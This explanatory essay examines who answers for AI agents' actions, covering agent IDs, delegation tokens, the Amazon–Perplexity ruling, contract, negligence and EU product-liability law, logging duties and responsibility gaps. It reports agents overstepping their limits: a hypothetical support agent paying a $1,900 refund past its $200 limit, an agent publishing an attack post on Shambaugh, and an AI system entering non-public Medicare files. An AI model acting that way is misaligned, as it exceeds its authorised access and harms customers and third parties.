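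An ID is of little use if others can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one in a deployer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first attack and digital signatures against the second. The deployer can prevent the third by using existing standards to bind the ID to a particular output. These measures don't guarantee that the ID's attributes are accurate, since a deployer can sign an out-of-date description.

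The ID need not contain anyone's name. The deployer can keep a private record of which user ran which instance and disclose it only to an investigator with a right to know. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores the ID of each agent that calls, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the user through IP addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time. The user could also break the links by copying instructions by hand into a new session.

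They therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. The retailer's support agent does both. But the customer already knows which retailer sold her the sofa, so an ID would add little to her complaint. It would be more useful to the retailer and the carrier, because they need to establish which agent sent each message.

### Authority that narrows at each step

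An ID shows which agent acted but not whether anyone authorised the action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding that information to technology that websites already use. OpenID Connect lets people sign in to one site through an account with a company such as Google. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, for example so that a calendar can read an airline itinerary. The proposal uses three tokens, which here are small signed data files and have nothing to do with a language model's units of text:

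1. The user signs in with an identity provider, which issues a *user ID token*.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. An *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limits.
3. The user signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents its credentials to a service, which verifies them before granting access.

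At the retailer, the payments manager might sign this delegation token:

```
From:     Payments manager, for the retailer
To:       Support agent
May:      look up returns; arrange collections;
          refund the account that paid for the order
Limit:    $200 per order
Expires:  today, 20:00
```

South and colleagues argue that a language model is too unreliable to enforce permissions written in ordinary language. They propose that the model translate the manager's instruction into precise rules, which the manager would check and conventional software would then apply. The manager might still miss a mistake in the translation, and South and colleagues leave tests of the translation's reliability to future work.

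The support agent also needs help from the carrier's agent, which should receive only the authority necessary for its task. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with an exact statement of what it understands it may read, and the first agent or the user approves that statement. The sofa return might work like this, with an invented order number:

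| Who grants authority | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments manager | Support agent | Looking up returns, arranging collections, and refunding up to $200 per order |
| Support agent | Carrier's agent | Reading the address for order 4471, collecting one sofa, and reporting the collection |
| Carrier's agent | Driver's app | Seeing that address until 18:00 and confirming the collection |

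No agent can pass on authority it does not have, and each grant is narrower than the one before, so the carrier's agent cannot issue refunds and the driver's app cannot look up other customers. The carrier's agent also needs a credential from the carrier, because the retailer's grant defines what the agent may do but does not show which company it works for.

With these tokens, the payment system would have refused the $1,900 refund at 14:02. To let it through, the manager would have had to sign a new token for that amount, order and account, and would then have been the obvious person to ask about it. The retailer's software could also have rejected a collection report with the wrong order number at 13:58, because the chain of tokens would have authorized the carrier's agent to report only on order 4471.

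These checks work only if the receiving system enforces them. If the retailer never connected its payment system to the tokens, the $200 limit would be as easy to ignore as the sentence in the agent's instructions.

Signed purchase mandates apply the same idea to shopping by putting the customer's permission into a document that the seller and the payment company can check. South and colleagues warn against giving an agent a credit card number and telling it to stay within budget. They would keep the card details with the booking service and have software enforce a spending limit. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a customer who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price. A customer who will be away signs one in advance, stating the kind of purchase the agent may make and its conditions. If the agent buys something else, the mandate is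 evidence that the customer did not agree to it. A customer's mandate to buy the sofa would not authorise the refund, however, because that money belongs to the retailer.

### Adoption and the Amazon ruling

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that most did not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI. Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy* puts the number at 21, and reports that only seven agents had published stable labels or internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. The survey relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves without documenting it. Disclosing that an agent is AI also does not reveal who runs it.

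Common standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked the public how organisations should identify and authorise agents, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's actions (NIST, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* describes the planned result as a practice guide based on commercially available technology. Such a guide would help companies that chose to follow it, but it would be voluntary.

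A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tested whether a website can use anti-hacking law against an agent that does not identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter sent in October of that year, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

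A federal court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the anti-hacking statute concerns access by a person, and the court found that this person was the user, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that direct contact, or a more autonomous agent, might have led to a different result. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

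The court did not decide whether agents must identify themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that Amazon can still try to enforce its terms as a contract. Amazon knew whose account was in use, because its customers were logged in, but could not tell whether a person or an agent was using it, whereas Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent but not whose it was.

### Anonymity and access

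Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. Identifying someone can expose them to retaliation out of proportion to what they did.

Identifiers also make surveillance easier. Chan and colleagues warn that a long-running agent's activity could reveal a great deal about its user, and that governments could force deployers to name the users of particular systems. In the scheme proposed by South and colleagues, the identity provider could track an agent across every service it visits. They suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps let only government authorities see it.

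These measures limit who can see the name, but somebody must still hold it, and thieves or an overreaching government could get it. That risk seems acceptable for a $1,900 payment, since banks already know their customers. It is harder to justify for an agent that helps someone publish political criticism.

A label that marks an agent as automated can do harm even if it names nobody. In the Amazon case, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that anti-hacking law should not prohibit tools that act at a user's direction, because journalists and researchers use such tools to study online platforms. A platform that could recognise every automated visitor could also shut out the people investigating it. Chan and colleagues would still admit agents without IDs, possibly with limits on how many requests they can make, but a platform that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to do the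 same.

An ID requirement could also shut out people who run their own agents, or force them to use a large company's service. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automated the security certificates that websites need. This would make IDs easy to get, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that its holder controls a website's address, not who the holder is. An equally simple ID for agents would let small operators keep running their own, but it wouldn't give Shambaugh anyone to contact. Checking the operator's identity would solve that problem, but it would cost more and reduce privacy.

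Shambaugh himself raises the problem of models that people can download and run on their own computers. No AI company can attach an ID to an agent running on such a model or shut it down. The usual answer is to put the requirement on the services an agent uses, such as banks and telephone companies. This could have worked for MJ Rathbun, because its blog posts, comments and code all went through GitHub, which could have asked for its operator's details.

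But GitHub would first have had to know that the account belonged to an agent. If agents can pass for people, a service must either trust operators to declare their agents, which the worst operators will not do, or ask everyone for proof. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs from visitors that fail tests designed to detect software, but they expect those tests to become less reliable as AI improves. The rule would then apply to human users too, which makes the anonymity objection much stronger.

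### Stolen credentials and misused authority

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. A stolen ID could be worse than none, because it points investigators to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Delegation tokens can limit the damage because they expire and their owners can revoke them. A thief who stole the support agent's token could refund at most $200 per order, only to accounts that had paid for orders, and only until 20:00. Tokens offer less protection when an owner willingly lends an agent's credentials to someone else.

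A genuine token can also authorise a harmful act. Suppose the manager had set the limit at $2,000, and the support agent, after receiving a correct collection report, looked up the wrong order. The $1,900 payment would pass the payment system's checks because the receiving account had paid for an order, the amount was within the limit, and every signature was valid. A narrower token, for order 4471 alone, would have blocked that payment, but a person or program would then have to issue a token for every return and get the order number right.

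The same is true of the attack on Shambaugh. The operator said they had told the agent to blog frequently and to answer comments without consulting them. A delegation token reflecting those instructions would have permitted the post. It would also have led Shambaugh to the operator on the first day, and the operator might then have had to hand over the messages that only they had.

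## Who answers in law for what an agent does

A claimant who has found the person behind an agent still needs a legal ground for making that person pay. Nobody can sue the agent itself, so a court looks for a promise the principal broke, a precaution someone failed to take, or a defect in the software. The claimant must prove something different in each case, and the other side often holds the records.

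### Contracts made by software

American law dealt with contracts between machines long before language models. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14 of the act (in Massachusetts, the General Court's *Section 14*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. The support agent and the carrier's agent can therefore commit their companies to a collection. An agent can also make a contract with an individual, so if the support agent offers the customer $100 to settle her complaint and she accepts, the retailer probably owes it to her.

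The act attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from something that person did, and under the drafters' comments this includes the work of an electronic agent, "the tool, of the person". The person supplies the necessary intention by programming the machine and putting it to use. One example in the comments is a computer that orders goods when it receives certain information about stock. The retailer's intention is harder to find in an offer that nobody programmed, but the retailer did choose to let a language model talk to its customers. The $200 limit also wouldn't help the retailer much against a customer who had never heard of it, because courts generally hold a shop to a bargain made by an assistant who seemed to have the authority to make it.

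To recover her refund under the contract, the customer only has to prove that the retailer promised it, that she returned the sofa, and that the money is overdue. If the retailer replies that it has already paid, it normally has to prove the payment.

The act also covers errors in messages. Suppose the retailer and the carrier had agreed to check every order number against the customer's address. If the retailer did the check but the carrier did not, the retailer could disregard a faulty message that the check would have caught. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies. That law also usually lets the retailer reclaim the $1,900 from the customer who received it if the retailer can show that it paid by mistake, although a customer who has spent the money in good faith may have a defence. The obvious evidence would be a log showing which return the agent was processing.

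### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

Negligence is causing someone else a loss by failing to take reasonable care. It matters most to people who have no contract with the defendant, or whose contract does not cover what went wrong.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused the reduction.

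British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show it was more likely than not that the airline owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

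The outcome depended largely on records. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers therefore assumed that the airline had withheld this evidence because it would not help its case (an "adverse inference"), and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight.

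*Moffatt* is a weak precedent for agents. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked and did not have to consider an agent that moves money or deals with another company's agent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant is compatible with *Moffatt*, but it was decided under an anti-hacking statute and does not settle who pays when an agent causes a loss.

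A claimant in negligence also has to show what reasonable care would have involved, and that changes as safeguards become common. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a product that ServiceNow launched in October. In a demonstration, an agent allowed to make refunds under $25 paid one of $18, but the system blocked one of $40 regardless of what the model had concluded. As more retailers use such controls, it will become harder for any retailer to argue that a sentence in the agent's instructions was a sufficient precaution.

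### Employees and software

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. The claimant must prove that an employee committed a wrong and that it was closely enough connected with the job. If the payments manager carelessly switched off the approval alerts and someone suffered a loss for which the law allows a claim, the retailer would be liable.

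The rule does not easily extend to the support agent. It makes an employer liable for a wrong that someone else committed, and software cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. A court could extend the rule by analogy, perhaps by asking whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been negligent. This would help a claimant who could not identify a careless person in the company. It would not make the retailer liable for everyone in the chain, because companies are not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors, such as the carrier.

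California has taken a narrower approach. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

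The law is simple, but it's unclear how much difference it makes. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, there were no examples of defendants who had won with this defence. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others were at fault. So although the developer can't blame the agent, it can blame the retailer for leaving the limit out of the payment system. The claimant still has to prove that somebody was negligent.

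### Defective software in Europe

Product liability does not depend on carelessness. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly treats software as a product, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text left products marketed on that date under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so a correction in May 2026 brought them under the new rules.

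The directive does not cover the missing $1,900, because it compensates individuals only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these harms. It does not cover damage to reputation, so Shambaugh would have had no claim under it either. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any business.

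To bring the case within the directive, suppose the customer lives in the EU and has sent the sofa for repair instead of returning it. The support agent mistakenly orders its disposal, and the carrier has it crushed. The customer has lost property worth $1,900 and can claim against the developer as manufacturer. The retailer is not automatically liable, because it only used the software. It might count as a manufacturer if it had branded the agent as its own product, or had substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control and then put it into service.

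Several common defences would not help the developer. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if it came from a software update within their control. The retailer's mistakes contributed to the damage, but a third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A contract can't limit the developer's liability to her either. The developer could still try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may remove that defence.

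The directive also gives suppliers a reason to identify one another. If the customer cannot identify a liable company established in the EU, she can ask any distributor of the software to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

### The same mistake with and without logs

Even if a fire destroyed the retailer's logs, the customer could prove her contract claim under American law with her receipt and bank statement. But to recover its own loss from the developer, the retailer would have to prove that the agent made the payment without approval and that the developer's breach caused the loss. The retailer would probably rely on a contract term in which the developer accepted the $200 limit, because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have a contract with each other.

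Suppose the agent's logs show that it referred all 600 refunds above $200 to an employee before the latest update, but paid 9 out of 150 without asking afterwards. The retailer still has the burden of proof, but the developer now needs to respond, and might do so with evidence that the retailer rewrote the agent's instructions on the same day. If there were no logs, the developer could probably win without calling any witnesses. Section 1714.46 would make no difference, because the developer would not need to blame the agent.

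The retailer would also have to persuade the court that its logs are genuine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act prevents a court from excluding a record solely because it is electronic, but the party offering the record must still lay the usual foundation for it. A hash of the log that the retailer gave the carrier at the time would help show that nobody had altered the log since.

In the European version of the case, missing evidence can change what the customer has to prove. She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her repair booking and the carrier's disposal notice. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. What happens next depends on the records:

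| The developer's records | Effect on the customer's claim |
|---|---|
| Its logs show that the agent chose disposal although the booking was for a repair | She has strong evidence of a defect |
| Its logs show that a retailer's employee selected disposal | Her claim against the developer probably fails |
| It has logs but does not disclose them | The court presumes that the software was defective |
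| It has no logs | She needs another presumption, or other evidence |

If there are no logs, the court also presumes a defect when she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Crushing a sofa that was booked for repair sounds like an obvious malfunction, but she must show that the malfunction was the support agent's and not the carrier's. The court also presumes a defect, or its link with the damage, if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect.

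The developer can rebut all these presumptions, and logs would often be its best evidence. In the American case, a lack of evidence hurts whichever side has to prove the point. The European Union's directive shifts some of that risk to the company that made the software. It leaves a gap if only the retailer has the logs, because the duty to disclose applies to the defendant. The customer would then depend on national rules for obtaining evidence from somebody she is not suing.

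### Legal duties to keep logs

A duty to disclose evidence does not require anyone to create it, but the EU's AI Act adds logging requirements for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of automatically recording events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, and normally for at least six months.

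These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It postponed most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include the articles on logs (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the obligations start on 2 August 2028.

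Even then, most customer service would probably fall outside these rules. The National Law Review lists the stand-alone uses as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A retailer's refund agent does not obviously fit any of these, so the AI Act would not require the retailer to log the $1,900 payment. Tax and accounting rules would still require some record of it.

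Once the logging duties apply, they may affect product liability cases. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. A claimant could argue that the logging rules are such a requirement. The developer would reply that a log helps people investigate damage but does not prevent it. Both arguments have some force, since one purpose of the AI Act's logs is to identify situations in which a system may present a risk.

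Six months is also short compared with the time allowed for bringing a claim. Under the directive, an injured person has three years from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A company could therefore keep its logs for the minimum period and still have none when a claim arrives.

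### Who should bear the loss

Lawmakers are still arguing about whether these rules put the loss on the right party. An Australian parliamentary committee reported on 24 November 2026 and made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22, as Neely paraphrases it, is that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when AI agents carry out tasks that those people or companies would otherwise be responsible for. This rules out blaming the agent, but it does not settle how the retailer, developer and carrier should share a loss.

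One proposal is strict liability for deployers, which would make the retailer pay for harm its agent causes even if the retailer had been careful. The European Parliament proposed a version of this in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI. The claimant would have to prove only the harm and that the agent caused it. The deployer decides what to use the agent for, earns money from it and can withdraw it, so the deployer has good reason to weigh the danger against the benefit. The customer's contract already gives her much the same protection for her refund. Strict liability would matter more to someone who has no contract with the retailer, such as a neighbour whose furniture the driver took because the support agent sent the wrong address.

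The objection is that deployers often cannot see or correct the cause of the harm. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. It would put responsibility on those best able to prevent the harm. The argument is strong if an update made thousands of retailers' agents ignore their limits, since no retailer could have fixed the model. It is much weaker if the retailer could have prevented the mistake by setting a limit in its own payment system.

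Another approach shares liability along the supply chain. Under the European Union's directive, several companies can be jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the rest. The injured person doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the developer's software or in a component from another firm. The companies, which are more likely to have the logs, have to settle that among themselves.

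This seems the fairest arrangement for the customer, but the directive applies it only to the companies it makes liable, which don't usually include ordinary deployers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to fill part of this gap by helping claimants prove that a developer or deployer was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the regulation of AI.

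Criminal law is another possibility. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* reports that, after an AI system entered non-public Medicare files, a separate Australian review raised possible changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Prosecution might deter a company that treats compensation as a business expense, but it would not by itself compensate anyone harmed.

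### Defendants who cannot pay

None of these rules helps a claimant if the defendant has no money, and they may do little to make such a defendant careful. Suppose a one-person business with $5,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $1,000 and removes the risk is well worth buying. But the business can lose at most $5,000, so its own expected loss is only $50 a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

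Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the whole loss would need to charge at least $5,000 a year without the safeguard and far less with it, so the business would then gain by installing it. The injured party would also have someone to collect from. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal included compulsory insurance for this reason, just as motor insurance laws require it of drivers.

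The comparison with cars is imperfect. Insurers have long experience of road accidents, and most of these happen independently. A single faulty software update, however, could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers would have to charge more to cover that risk, or exclude it. They would also need to know whether a customer had installed the safeguard and how often the customer's agent made mistakes. Policies could require logs for this purpose, which would extend record-keeping to businesses that the AI Act does not cover. Compulsory insurance would do nothing about an operator who ignored the requirement and could not be found.

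Joint liability can protect a claimant when one liable company is insolvent, as long as another is solvent. The European directive also allows member states to compensate people through special schemes, preferably without public money, if the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, but it does not require them to create such schemes.

Some would make the agent itself a legal person. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Company law offers a precedent, since a company can own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent with its own funds could pay the customer directly, even if nobody could establish which of several firms was at fault.

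Somebody would still have to provide the agent's funds. If the developer could set up the support agent as a legal person with $500 in its account, the customer would win her case but recover barely a quarter of her money, while the developer kept its profits. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who profit from AI might use legal personality to avoid liability for its consequences. A law could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. The customer's protection would then come from that money or insurance, which a law could require the retailer or the developer to provide without making the agent a legal person.

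### Logs that help the other side

A company that keeps thorough logs may be collecting evidence against itself. Suppose the retailer searches its records after the sofa complaint and finds 40 other misdirected refunds that no customer has noticed. It can no longer plausibly deny those debts, and a court might treat the earlier mistakes as a warning it ignored. A competitor that recorded only the amount and time of each payment might have made the same mistakes but have no evidence of them, so the retailer's lawyers might well advise it to record less.

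Courts punish some ways of acting on this advice. In *Moffatt*, the airline lost a point because it did not produce evidence it was well placed to have. American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have preserved them for a lawsuit and intended to deprive the other side of them. That rule deters the retailer from deleting its logs after the customer threatens to sue, but does not require it to have kept logs in the first place.

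The European presumption has a similar weakness. It applies to a developer that fails to disclose evidence at its disposal, and a developer with no logs has none to disclose. A company that hides its logs may therefore be worse off than one that never kept any. The other presumptions reduce the advantage of keeping no logs, because a developer without them will find it difficult to rebut those presumptions. They do not remove it, because the customer must first show an obvious malfunction or that a defect is likely.

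The incentive also depends on which side of a dispute the company expects to be on. The retailer's logs could cost it money when customers bring claims, but they are also its best chance of recovering the $1,900 from the developer or the carrier. Neely advises businesses whose agents spend money, make commitments or advise customers to set up their records before the first complaint, because afterwards they will have only the agent's version of events. This is good advice for a company that expects to defend or bring a claim, but it is less persuasive for a developer that has disclaimed liability by contract and whose customers bear the burden of proof.

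Strict liability would give the retailer less reason to avoid keeping logs. The retailer would owe compensation whether or not the logs showed that it had been careless, and it would want them to help recover the money from others. But the claimant would still have to link the harm to the retailer's agent, and a missing log could make that impossible. Lawmakers could go further and presume that link whenever a deployer failed to keep legally required records, though they would first have to require such records for refund agents.

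## The view that records and commitments do not settle responsibility

A court can order the retailer to repay the customer without deciding whether anyone deserves blame for the mistake. Some philosophers think that when software acts for people, nobody may deserve blame, however good the logs and contracts are. Some social scientists worry that people will still blame whoever was closest to the machine.

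### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person fairly bears responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would create such gaps, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the argument to weapons. Together their case runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
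2. A learning machine acts on rules it has formed from experience, which its maker and its operator can neither fully know nor control.
3. So if one of those rules leads to harm, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible.
4. The machine cannot bear blame either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias explains that with ordinary products, the maker passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Learning machines upset this division. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody told the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. The lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot work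 without making some errors.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control it. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire, but it seems unfair to punish the officer for a target that the aircraft chose. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

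Sparrow finds the same difficulty with child soldiers. They are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too young to be responsible for what they do.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Although nobody at the retailer chose to pay the wrong customer, people did choose to give the agent access to the payment system, and they could have put a limit there. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Sparrow accepts that programmers are responsible if they were negligent.

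That leaves cases in which everybody took sensible precautions and the agent still did something they had no reason to expect. Suppose the retailer had built a $200 limit into its payment system and tested the agent on thousands of returns, and the agent then paid the wrong customer in instalments that were each within the limit. The first retailer this happened to might fairly say it could not have expected it, but a retailer that had read about that case could not, so this kind of gap in responsibility tends to close as people learn how agents fail.

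Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, the customer could receive compensation even if nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires.

### Many hands and the nearest person

Knowledge and control can belong to different people even when no learning machine is involved. A supervisor at the retailer may have noticed in tests that the agent sometimes ignored its limit. An engineer who could have built the limit into the payment system may never have heard about the tests. Neither had both the knowledge and the control that the first premise requires, although the company as a whole did. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands can therefore arise inside a single company. She listed three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software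 companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

Logs could identify the supervisor and the engineer, but they would not show how to divide the blame between them. Somebody would still have to decide whether the supervisor should have spoken up and whether the engineer should have asked.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with who gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, and this protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light wrongly suggested that a valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who had relied on the light.

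At the retailer, the payments manager is the obvious person to hold responsible. Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve 400 refunds a day, with ten seconds for each. If the manager approves one that should have been refused, the log will show the manager's name, the time and the click, but probably not the decision a year earlier to give one person so many approvals.

### The death in Tempe

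On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had data from the car's sensors and video of Vasquez, and could reconstruct the last six seconds in great detail. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

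| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
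| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

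Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them. The one-second pause was also deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the driver to step in, but the software did not warn her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

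The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

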